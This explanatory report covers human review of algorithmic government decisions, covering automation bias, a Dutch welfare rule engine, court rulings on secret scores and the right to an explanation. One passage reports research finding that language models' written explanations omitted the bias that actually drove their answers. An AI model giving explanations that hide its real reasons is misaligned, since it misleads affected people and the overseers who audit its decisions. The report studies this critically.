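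Skill can also fade when a machine does most of the work. Among officials, the risk is greatest for new staff, who may never acquire the skill. Afane and colleagues quote a Californian unemployment claims processor who still passed questions to senior colleagues after 17 years, because the real experts had been there for 25 years or more. An agency that hires people only to approve drafts may have no such experts in 2050.

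The clearest measurements of skill loss come from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

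Officials also have a reason to agree with the software because they can partly blame it if the decision turns out to be wrong, whereas they take all the blame for a wrong decision if they override it. Polish job centres used software in the 2010s to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Officials could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that the reasons included lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the software was objective.

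Accountability can also improve review. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer to others for their work. The effect may depend on which decisions officials must justify. Having to justify every decision gives them a reason to check them all, but if only overrides need justification, it is safer for them to agree with the system.

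### When does review add errors?

A reviewer who catches many of a tool's mistakes can still make the results worse by reversing correct decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 percent of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reverses 3 percent of the right ones. That fixes 150 errors and creates 285 new ones, leaving 635 wrong decisions instead of 500.

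The reviewer in this example is ten times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one, which would normally count as good judgement. The trouble is that the right decisions outnumber the wrong ones by 19 to 1. Let e be the share of the tool's decisions that are wrong, c the share of wrong decisions the reviewer corrects, and r the share of right decisions the reviewer reverses. Then:

share wrong after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × r

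Review reduces the number of errors if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes:

e × c > (1 − e) × r

Rearranging this gives:

e > r / (c + r)

For this reviewer, the threshold is 0.03 divided by 0.33, or about 9 percent. The table shows results for tools of different quality, again with invented figures.

| Wrong decisions out of 10,000 | Errors fixed | Errors created | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
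| 100 | 30 | 297 | 367 |
| 500 | 150 | 285 | 635 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 270 | 970 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 240 | 1,640 |

A reviewer who improves decisions made with a poor tool therefore makes them worse with a good one, so an agency that improves its software should check again whether human review still helps.

The calculation treats every error as equally serious, which is often wrong. If the 10,000 decisions are all accusations of fraud, for example, clearing a guilty person costs the state money, while confirming a false accusation can ruin an innocent person. If correcting a false accusation matters more than 1.9 times as much as wrongly clearing someone (285 divided by 150), the review is worthwhile even though it increases the total number of errors.

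Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. In a 2005 visual search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers looked for particular objects in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 percent of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. If officials behave similarly, a more accurate tool leaves fewer errors to find but also makes reviewers more likely to miss those that remain.

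Few agencies know their own values of c and r. Many count overrides, but an override rate combines corrections with new mistakes. In the first example, the reviewer overrides 4.35 percent of decisions. Most of those overrides are wrong, but an agency could not tell that from the rate alone.

### How a data error could pass a Dutch caseworker

Avola is a rule engine that caseworkers in a Dutch municipality use to assess claims for welfare benefits. Legal experts check its rules, and the municipality stresses that a caseworker always makes the final decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines how this arrangement could fail, using a method from safety engineering. The method starts from a harm, such as the wrongful refusal of a benefit, and identifies which failures of control could allow it.

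One of their scenarios begins with out-of-date personal data. The details of the household below are invented, but the steps follow the analysis:

1. A woman's partner has moved out, but the population register still lists him at her address.
2. Avola retrieves the record and applies the rules correctly to a household that no longer exists. It recommends refusal because of his income.
3. The caseworker knows that Avola "implements the law" and assumes that it is free of the biases found in systems that learn from data. She does not ask who lives at the address.
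4. Disagreeing might also cost her time. An adviser from a civil society group suggested that caseworkers may have to justify departures from the recommendation to quality-assurance staff.
5. She approves the refusal, and the woman loses a benefit to which she is entitled.

The caseworker has some reason to trust the rules, which may well be correct. Her mistake is to trust the data as well. Legal experts could test Avola's rules thoroughly and never find this error, because it is in the data.

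The municipality might not learn from the mistake either. If the woman complains, the complaint goes to her caseworker. If nobody counts the complaints together, ten refusals caused by the same outdated register would look like ten unrelated cases. Avola's impact assessment contained no error rates and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

All of this is hypothetical. De Troya and colleagues did not observe a wrongful refusal, and none of their eight participants was a caseworker. The analysis identifies a possible source of error, which the municipality could check for cheaply by comparing a sample of recent refusals with up-to-date information from the applicants.

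### Do oversight rules make flawed tools acceptable?

Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and manuals for risk scores. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

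Green first argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. An agency can avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone sign them. Where officials have real discretion, they often override good advice and follow bad advice. None of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight, and the measures they propose have a poor record. For example, explaining a tool's output can increase people's trust in it even when it is wrong.

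Green then argues that a safeguard that does not work is worse than an obvious gap, because it makes a flawed tool look safe. Green's main example is the Wisconsin case of *Loomis*, in which the state's supreme court was worried about the accuracy of COMPAS but allowed it because judges keep their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a court has no reason to use a score unless it is allowed to change some sentences, in which case its errors matter.

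Oversight rules also shift responsibility down to frontline staff. Police in Detroit arrested a man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective, although the chief admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The people who chose to use the system had much more control over the risk than the detective did.

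Green proposes requiring an agency to justify a tool in writing before using it, with evidence that the tool suits the decision and that the planned human review works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed.

The evidence is arguably less one-sided than Green suggests. Hotline staff in Allegheny County did catch many faulty scores, as Green acknowledges, and automation bias seems weaker among experts doing their own work. Some judges also improve on an algorithm when they override it. The findings therefore support the narrower claim that nobody should assume human review works without testing it.

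Weak review may still be better than none. Michigan later reversed a smaller share of the fraud findings that involved an investigator than of those made by computer alone. This comparison is rough, and it does not really contradict Green, who opposes simply abandoning human oversight.

More seriously, approval in advance can fail too. Australian ministers approved Robodebt on the basis of a misleading proposal. The fault in Allegheny County appeared only once the tool was running, so even an honest assessment beforehand could have missed it. Agencies need people who can notice problems in individual cases, as well as an institution that can refuse a bad tool.

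Green's argument is most convincing as a rule about the burden of proof. If a law permits a risky tool because people review its output, the agency should have to show how many errors the reviewers catch and how many they introduce.

### What people contribute

There are reasons besides accuracy to involve people, who can contribute several things that current tools mostly lack. For example, they often know facts that nobody has recorded. The Allegheny score came from administrative data, while hotline staff also heard what the caller said about the child that day. A language model could read a transcript of the call, but it could not use information that was never recorded.

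An official can also hear the person affected, which helps to establish the facts because a claimant may not know which details matter until somebody asks. Being heard also matters in itself, since research that Green cites found that people experience evaluation by an algorithm as dehumanising. When de Troya and colleagues mapped how the municipality governs Avola, an ombudsman's researcher remarked that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

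People can recognise a situation that the rules did not anticipate. Suppose a worker quits because a flood has destroyed the only road to her workplace. A rule engine would check the listed kinds of good cause and find no match. An adjudicator can see that the list is incomplete, ask for guidance and suggest a change for future claims. Language models can handle unfamiliar facts better than rule engines can, but they have no authority to decide that an agency's policy should change.

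Finally, an official can answer for a decision by explaining it to the person it affects, apologising for it and facing consequences. Holding the official responsible is fair only if they had the information and power to decide otherwise. If they didn't, their signature mainly protects whoever designed the process from blame.

A reviewer who sees only the tool's summary, and never the claimant, does not add unrecorded facts or hear the claimant's account, so simply including a person in the process is not enough to secure these benefits.

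### Which remedies work?

Reviewers can form their own judgement before they see the tool's advice. Green considers this promising and cites experiments in which it improved decisions. It makes reviewers look at the evidence and leaves a record of what the advice changed. But the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also judged first, and wrong advice still made more of their correct judgements wrong than correct advice made their wrong ones right. Judging first also takes up much of the time the tool saves, so it may suit a random sample of cases or the decisions that can do the most harm.

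A tool can also defer, passing a case to a person along with the reason. This lets an agency concentrate its reviewers where errors are most common. In the earlier example, suppose the tool defers 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, and these contain 300 of the 500 errors. The same reviewer would fix 90 errors and create 21, leaving 431 in total, compared with 635 after reviewing every case.

Advice makes people less willing to admit uncertainty. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who saw AI advice were less likely to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for correct answers made them override the advice more often and improved their accuracy, but they were still less willing to say "I don't know" than without advice. An adjudicator who sees a confident recommendation may likewise decide a claim when another phone call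 is needed first. A tool that lists the missing facts could prevent this.

Afane and colleagues showed that a checklist can make a language model much better at deferring, but they did not test whether it improves human reviewers' decisions. They write that people can override wrong outputs only when the system signals its uncertainty. This claim seems too strong, since the hotline staff caught faulty scores without such a signal. Deferral also doesn't prevent errors the tool makes confidently, such as Avola's refusal in the invented case.

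The most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch errors is to plant some. The agency adds a known mistake to each of several closed cases, mixes them in with the real ones, and counts how many mistakes the reviewers catch. About 80 planted errors would be enough to estimate a catch rate of 30 percent to within 10 percentage points either way. Airport security has long done something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. The visual search experiments suggest this, but they involved a different task.

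The agency also needs to know how often reviewers reverse correct decisions. It can measure this by having a second official re-examine a sample of overrides without knowing what the tool or the first reviewer decided. The agency should tell staff in advance that it plants test cases, and no test decision should reach a real claimant.

Reviewers probably need more time per case, but there is only weak evidence that this would be enough. Time pressure made the medical experts' errors larger without making harmful changes more frequent, so extra time might help most by limiting serious mistakes. An agency could test this by giving randomly chosen reviewers smaller caseloads. A cheaper option would be to make disagreeing as easy as agreeing, for example by asking for one sentence of reasons either way.

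Reviewers need the authority to override a decision before they can correct it. Dutch childcare officials could read every file, but they had to enforce a rule that demanded full repayment. Many judges and officials already have this authority, though, and Green's evidence suggests that it does not improve decisions by itself. A modest barrier does not prevent overrides. In Allegheny County, staff dropped a third of the "mandatory" cases even though they needed a supervisor's approval to drop each one. Nobody knows whether they would have dropped the right cases more often without that requirement.

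Feedback on outcomes may improve human review. In experiments on predicting reoffending, laypeople who learned immediately whether they had been right did better than those who did not. A bail judge could receive a monthly list showing which defendants came back to court. Benefit claims have no such outcome to report, so feedback has to come from audits and appeals. Adjudicators who received feedback only from appeals would learn to approve more claims, whether or not those approvals were correct, because claimants contest refusals but rarely contest payments that are too generous.

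## What must affected people be told, and how can they contest a decision?

An appeal can catch an error that every reviewer missed, because the person affected often knows things the agency does not. But that person first has to learn which facts the decision depended on. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla note that when a Californian county refuses or stops food assistance, its notice is often the only justification that outsiders can see. In one of their cases, San Diego County stopped the benefits of someone who lived alone because "gross income exceeds the gross income limit for a household of one".

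The record of a later hearing shows that the county had counted $728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, against a limit of $2,082. A recipient who saw those figures could check each one and might know, for instance, that the unemployment benefit had already ended. The reason quoted from the notice contains no figures, so it gives the recipient little to dispute.

### Three causes of opacity

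People may be unable to see how a tool affected a decision because its owner keeps the method secret, because the method is too complicated to follow, or because nobody told them about the tool. Each problem needs a different remedy. The COMPAS formula is secret but probably simple, so publishing it would solve most of the problem. A claimant would learn nothing from the billions of numbers inside a language model, even if they were published. Dutch parents could hardly question the risk model that selected them for checks if they did not know it existed.

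An agency can disclose that it uses a tool, how the tool works in general, and why it produced a particular result. With the PSA pretrial score, a court could tell a defendant that the judge saw a score, publish the nine factors and their points, and show him his own calculation. The 22-year-old in the earlier example would then learn that his pending charge added three of the nine points in his new-arrest score. Nobody could work through a complicated model by hand, so the agency would have to explain each person's result.

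### What reasons can each kind of tool give?

| Tool | Reasons available | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | The rule, the facts entered and each step between them | Why the coder read an unclear rule that way |
| Case-based system | The closest earlier cases and how they differ from this one | Cases the search missed, and why an analyst chose those factors |
| Points score | The points that each fact added | Why a fact carries that many points |
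| Language model | Written reasons, often with quotations from the file | Whether those reasons produced the answer |

The worker who quit over a pay cut could dispute a rule engine's result by showing that she had worked 30 weeks, not 13. She could contest a case-based system's result by pointing out a difference between her claim and the precedent. A score is harder to contest. She could correct a wrong input, but she would need data on thousands of other people to challenge the weights.

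Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, argues that following a program's steps helps people only if the steps involve legal concepts or facts of the case, unlike the weights in a neural network. Branting adds that useful explanations are usually contrastive, meaning they show how a case differs from what the person expected. If a company's claim in a dispute over an internet address fails, for example, a system could explain that the company has not alleged that the address contains its trademark, so that the company knows what to add.

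### Explanations that miss the real cause

Some explanation methods build a simple imitation of the original model. The well-known method LIME changes the facts of a case slightly many times, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula describes how the model behaves for similar cases, but the model may have reached its output quite differently. Branting warns that misleading people in this way about the real basis of a decision could violate due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure.

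A model might learn to refuse claims from one factory's workers, nearly all of whom live in the same town. A second model, built to imitate the first and explain its decisions, could use the town instead of the factory and predict almost the same results. A refused worker who received that explanation might spend her appeal proving that she lives elsewhere, but the first model would still refuse her claim because of where she works.

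Language models have a similar problem. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their written explanations almost never mentioned this pattern. These were early models, but an agency that gives a newer model past decisions as examples should check for the same effect.

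An agency can test the stated reason for a model's decision by changing that fact and running the case again. If the stated reason for refusing a claim is that the worker "did not object", the agency can add an objection to the file. If the model still refuses the claim, either the stated reason was not the cause or the explanation left out a second reason. The claimant needs to know in either case.

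### Do explanations help people find errors?

Even an accurate explanation can fail to help. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how the model calculated its price were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

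In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants to solve mazes with an AI's advice. On hard mazes, participants followed wrong advice less often when explanations made the advice quicker to check. This suggests that agencies should prefer explanations people can verify quickly, such as an income figure with its date and source.

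Neither experiment involved people challenging decisions about themselves. Claimants have an advantage over these participants because they know their own circumstances, but they may not know the law. Branting complained in 2020 that researchers had hardly studied what people without lawyers need from such systems.

Software can also check whether a notice's reasons fit the law before the agency sends it. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built a solver to test explanations of food-assistance decisions, and it was right in about 98 percent of their tests. But they created the faulty examples by reversing the outcome and leaving the explanation unchanged, so that excess income, for instance, became a reason to approve. A real notice is more likely to contain a subtle mistake, such as using income from the wrong month.

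### A secret score in sentencing

Courts have had to decide how much of this information the law requires. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk on all three scales. When ruling out probation, the judge mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record.

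In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided in July 2016, Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument. In earlier cases, courts had found a violation where a judge relied on information that the defendant never saw, but Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record. He could have corrected those answers or argued that other facts made the scores wrong.

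Under this reasoning, checking the inputs substitutes for checking the calculation. Loomis could confirm that he had been arrested 12 times, but not find out how much those arrests added to his score or whether the program had calculated the score correctly. Even the lawyers for the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it compared each offender with others of the same gender. The court did not establish which side was right before approving the use of gender to improve accuracy.

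The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating it as the deciding factor in whether the person can safely stay in the community. Judges must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Every report with a COMPAS score must warn that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, that some studies have raised concerns about racial bias, that nobody has validated the tool in Wisconsin, and that its developers did not design it for sentencing.

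Warnings like these give a judge reason for caution but no way to tell whether this defendant's score is too high or too low. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". At the hearing, the judges repeatedly asked how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused, over Abrahamson's dissent, to accept a brief from the company that made COMPAS.

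### Teachers with scores nobody could check

A Texas court took secrecy more seriously the following year. Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which compared their pupils' test progress with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret from both the teachers and the district. The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017).

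According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the scores made up half of a teacher's appraisal in some years, and the district aimed to retain no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The district argued that a low score was only one factor in a dismissal. The judge did not believe that an official hearing a teacher's case could freely ignore the score that the district used to define "ineffective".

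The district admitted that it did not audit the scores and that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get. Each score also depended on everyone else's, so a teacher needed data on all the others to check her own. The district did not promptly correct mistakes it found, because SAS would have had to repeat the analysis for the whole district at extra cost, and other teachers' scores might have changed.

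The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests. Their samples were destroyed before the controllers could have them retested, and an appeal court found the process unfair. Similarly, Houston's teachers could not test the evidence against them. The judge accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but held that the district could not base dismissals on them if this denied teachers due process. The remedy in such a case was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

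The judge's ruling allowed the claim about fair procedure to go to trial and was not a final judgment. The two sides settled in October 2017. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

The judge also dismissed the claim that the scores were too unreliable to use, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" as long as the tools are rational. The teachers therefore had a strong argument for being allowed to check whether SAS had followed its own method correctly, but they had no right to be scored by a good method.

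The Houston and Loomis decisions conflict less than they seem to, because in both cases how much the person was entitled to know depended partly on how much weight the score carried. The judge in Loomis had given other reasons for the sentence and later stated that it would have been the same without the score. In Houston, official policy tied dismissal to the score.

### When is a score itself the decision?

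Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally bars organisations from making a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation could try to avoid this rule by having software calculate a score and a person make the formal decision.

The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, limits this tactic. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked what data it held on her, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose the factors and their weights. It also argued that lenders make the decisions, not SCHUFA.

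The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays such a "determining role". Otherwise, the credit agency could refuse to explain the score on the grounds that it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a formula it had never seen.

The case concerned private lending, but the same reasoning could apply to an agency whose staff nearly always follow a tool. Polish job centre staff almost never changed the software's result, so its profiles would probably have counted as decisions. Amsterdam's Smart Check only selected applications for further investigation, so its results are less likely to count as decisions.

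Agreement between scores and decisions is poor evidence on its own that the scores determine the decisions. The judge in Dane County usually matched the PSA's recommendation without seeing it. To find out whether a score effectively decides cases, an agency should measure how often staff change their minds after seeing it and what happens to people with bad scores.

### The right to an explanation

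The CJEU settled what an organisation must explain once a decision counts as automated in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too weak. When she asked why, she received information suggesting that her credit was very good. Dun & Bradstreet explained only that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting".

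Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU read this as a right to learn which personal data the organisation used and how it actually used them to reach the result. An organisation cannot meet this duty by supplying a complex formula or describing every step, because few people could understand either. It must explain the decision even if the system is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result.

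For the 22-year-old defendant, such an explanation might be that his new-arrest score would have been lower without the pending charge. He would not learn from it whether a pending charge should be worth three points, and if the explanation were about his age, he would have nothing to correct.

Organisations can no longer refuse an explanation just by invoking trade secrecy. The CJEU's ruling overrode an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Organisations must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. This is a sensible compromise, because an official with an expert can test whether an explanation is true, which the woman in this case could not do alone. But the process can be very slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that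 the company owed her a better explanation, and the CJEU ruled more than five years later.

The Texas court wanted teachers to be able to reproduce their scores, while the CJEU wanted people to understand theirs. A formula and a complete set of data would make a score reproducible but not understandable, and a short explanation would not be enough to reproduce it. A person contesting a decision needs both a plain explanation for herself and a full record that someone can check on her behalf.

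### The law in late 2026

| Law | Decisions covered | What people get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Significant decisions made solely by automated means | A ban with exceptions, an explanation, human review and a chance to contest | In force |
| EU AI Act | Significant decisions based on high-risk AI, even if a person makes them | Notice, and an explanation of the AI's role | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
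| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to comment, human review and a chance to contest | In force since February 2026 |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal administrative decisions that software makes or helps to make | Notice and reasons that depend on the likely impact | In force |
| Australia's Privacy Act | Significant decisions that software makes or substantially contributes to | A general description in the privacy policy | Starts on 10 December 2026 |

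The GDPR allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and protects the person's rights. Benefit agencies mostly need such a law. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that the law must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their view and challenge the decision. Police and criminal courts come under a separate EU directive, so the ruling does not directly determine how a European criminal court should treat a score like COMPAS.

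The AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with AI's help. Its high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and AI that helps judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to the facts. The category excludes transcription and similar support tasks. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override or stop them. Such oversight often fails in practice, and the Act sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch.

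The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so people probably cannot rely on it before then. Some will never be able to, because the Act does not cover software that only executes rules written by people, which probably excludes many rule engines. A claimant wrongly refused by a rule engine would still have to rely on the GDPR and ordinary administrative law.

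Britain has loosened its version of Article 22 and now generally permits automated decisions with safeguards. It keeps a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. British courts may consider the two CJEU judgments but need not follow them.

Canada's directive sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive also applies to tools that only assist officials, so an agency cannot avoid it by having an official sign off on a tool's output. It binds only federal bodies, which leaves out provincial benefits offices and courts.

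Australia has so far reformed the least, although its Robodebt scheme is the best-known failure. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must list the kinds of significant decisions that software makes or substantially helps to make, and the kinds of personal information it uses. They do not have to give reasons for particular decisions. The Robodebt inquiry had recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions, with a plain explanation for the public and business rules that independent experts can examine. The government began consulting on such a framework in November 2024.

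### How complete are algorithm registers?

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use, so that people can learn about a tool before it affects them. Measuring how complete a register is requires a separate list of the tools in use, which few governments have. Registers can have large gaps. Britain made entries compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025.

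An entry can also leave out important hazards. De Troya and colleagues examined a Dutch city's register, which lists 18 systems in use and two retired ones. The entry for Avola, the rule engine for welfare claims, covers its data sources, the laws it applies, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure. It also records that the city did two impact assessments. But the researchers and their eight participants identified hazards that they could not have found from the register alone, such as people being unable to contest a wrongful refusal.

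The Rotterdam Court of Auditors examined that city's register in 2024 and concluded that its intended audience was unclear. Some critics would rather write registers for ombudsmen, journalists and advice organisations, who can interpret technical information and act on it. This seems right, because a claimant needs to know what happened in her own case, while an ombudsman could use error rates, override rates and the number of successful appeals to spot a pattern across many cases.

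Registers can be useful even if few people read them. De Troya and colleagues cite research showing that having to fill in a register makes organisations take stock of their systems and check the risks. Auditors could make registers more complete by comparing them with purchasing records, since agencies usually have to pay for their tools.

### Do people accept decisions by machines?

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a survey experiment on British attitudes to government use of AI. Participants read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits or bail assessments, carried out either by people or with AI. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Trust and the sense of control both fell sharply when the description mentioned that people could not understand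 the AI's decisions, that they could not challenge them, or that the government could no longer manage without AI.

An American study suggests that a fair procedure can reduce distrust of automated decisions. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that laypeople considered human judges fairer than AI judges in otherwise identical proceedings, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave understandable decisions. In the Netherlands, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that explaining a decision increased trust more than giving outsiders access to the algorithm.

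These experiments asked people to imagine a decision, and someone who has just lost a benefit may react differently. Acceptance is also a poor goal in itself, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong refusal could make people more satisfied and less likely to appeal. Agencies should therefore judge a notice by whether it helps people find mistakes in the decision.

### A notice for the pay-cut claim

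A usable notice should contain:

- the result, and the deadline and cost of an appeal
- who made the decision, what the software did and whether it recommended a result
- each fact that mattered, with its source
- the rule, and how the facts led to the result
- what would have changed the result
- how to correct a fact, see the file and get help

In one version of the pay-cut claim, the employer replied that ten colleagues had accepted the same cut, so no precedent decided the case. If the adjudicator then refused the claim, the agency could send this letter:

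> We have refused your claim for unemployment benefit. You can appeal for free until 30 April. An adjudicator, J. Marsh, made this decision. Software read your file, checked your weeks of work and searched for similar claims. It found no earlier decision that settled yours, so it did not recommend a result. You worked 30 weeks, and the law requires 20. Because you quit, you also needed good cause. A pay cut is good cause if it was unreasonable, you objected, and you did not accept it. Your email of 2 March shows that you objected, and you left within a week. We refused your claim because we do not think the cut was unreasonable. Your employer cut your pay by 29 percent, from $35 to $25 an hour, and the local rate for your job is $32 to $38. Both facts helped your claim, but your employer's accounts show that it was losing money, and your employer told us that ten of your colleagues accepted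 the same cut. When we asked you about this on 20 March, you did not know what they had agreed. In an earlier case, we had to pay a welder who quit after a similar cut at a firm that was losing money. That firm had cut only the welder's pay. If your colleagues did not accept the cut, the welder's case means that we must pay you too. You can send us anything that shows this, or give us their names and we will contact them. You can also tell us if any other fact in this letter is wrong. A different adjudicator will decide your appeal and can hear you by phone or in person. You can call 555-0100 for free help or a copy of your file, including your employer's statement, the welder's case and the software's record.

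The sentence about her colleagues is probably the most useful, because she learns from it which fact could reverse the decision. The offer to contact them matters because she may have no way to get statements from people she no longer works with. The accounts are included because the employer's losses now count towards the refusal, and the adjudicator should not take the employer's word for those losses.

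The agency can test a letter like this before using it. It could give volunteers a short description of a claim and a letter with one wrong fact, then count how many find the mistake and know how to report it. If most of them miss the mistake, the letter needs rewriting.

### An appeal that can change the result

The adjudicator who hears the appeal should see the original documents and form a view before reading the first decision. Someone hearing the appeal also needs the authority to reject the agency's interpretation of a rule as well as its findings of fact. Otherwise a claimant harmed by a mistake in how the rule was coded will get the same wrong decision on appeal.

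An agency that demands money should wait until the appeal is over before collecting it, which Michigan did not always do. The agency should also accept a late appeal from someone who never saw the notice.

The agency should keep a record of the data, the software version, the output and any changes that staff made. Without this record, nobody can reconstruct a decision after the supplier updates its model. The agency should be able to show the record to an independent expert even when a contract protects the supplier's method, and it can insist on this before it buys the tool.

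Finally, when an appeal succeeds, the agency should look for other people with the same problem. In Australia, each tribunal ruling against income averaging helped only the person who had appealed. If the pay-cut worker wins because the software misread a date, the agency should find every file with the same misreading and correct those decisions without waiting for claimants to notice.
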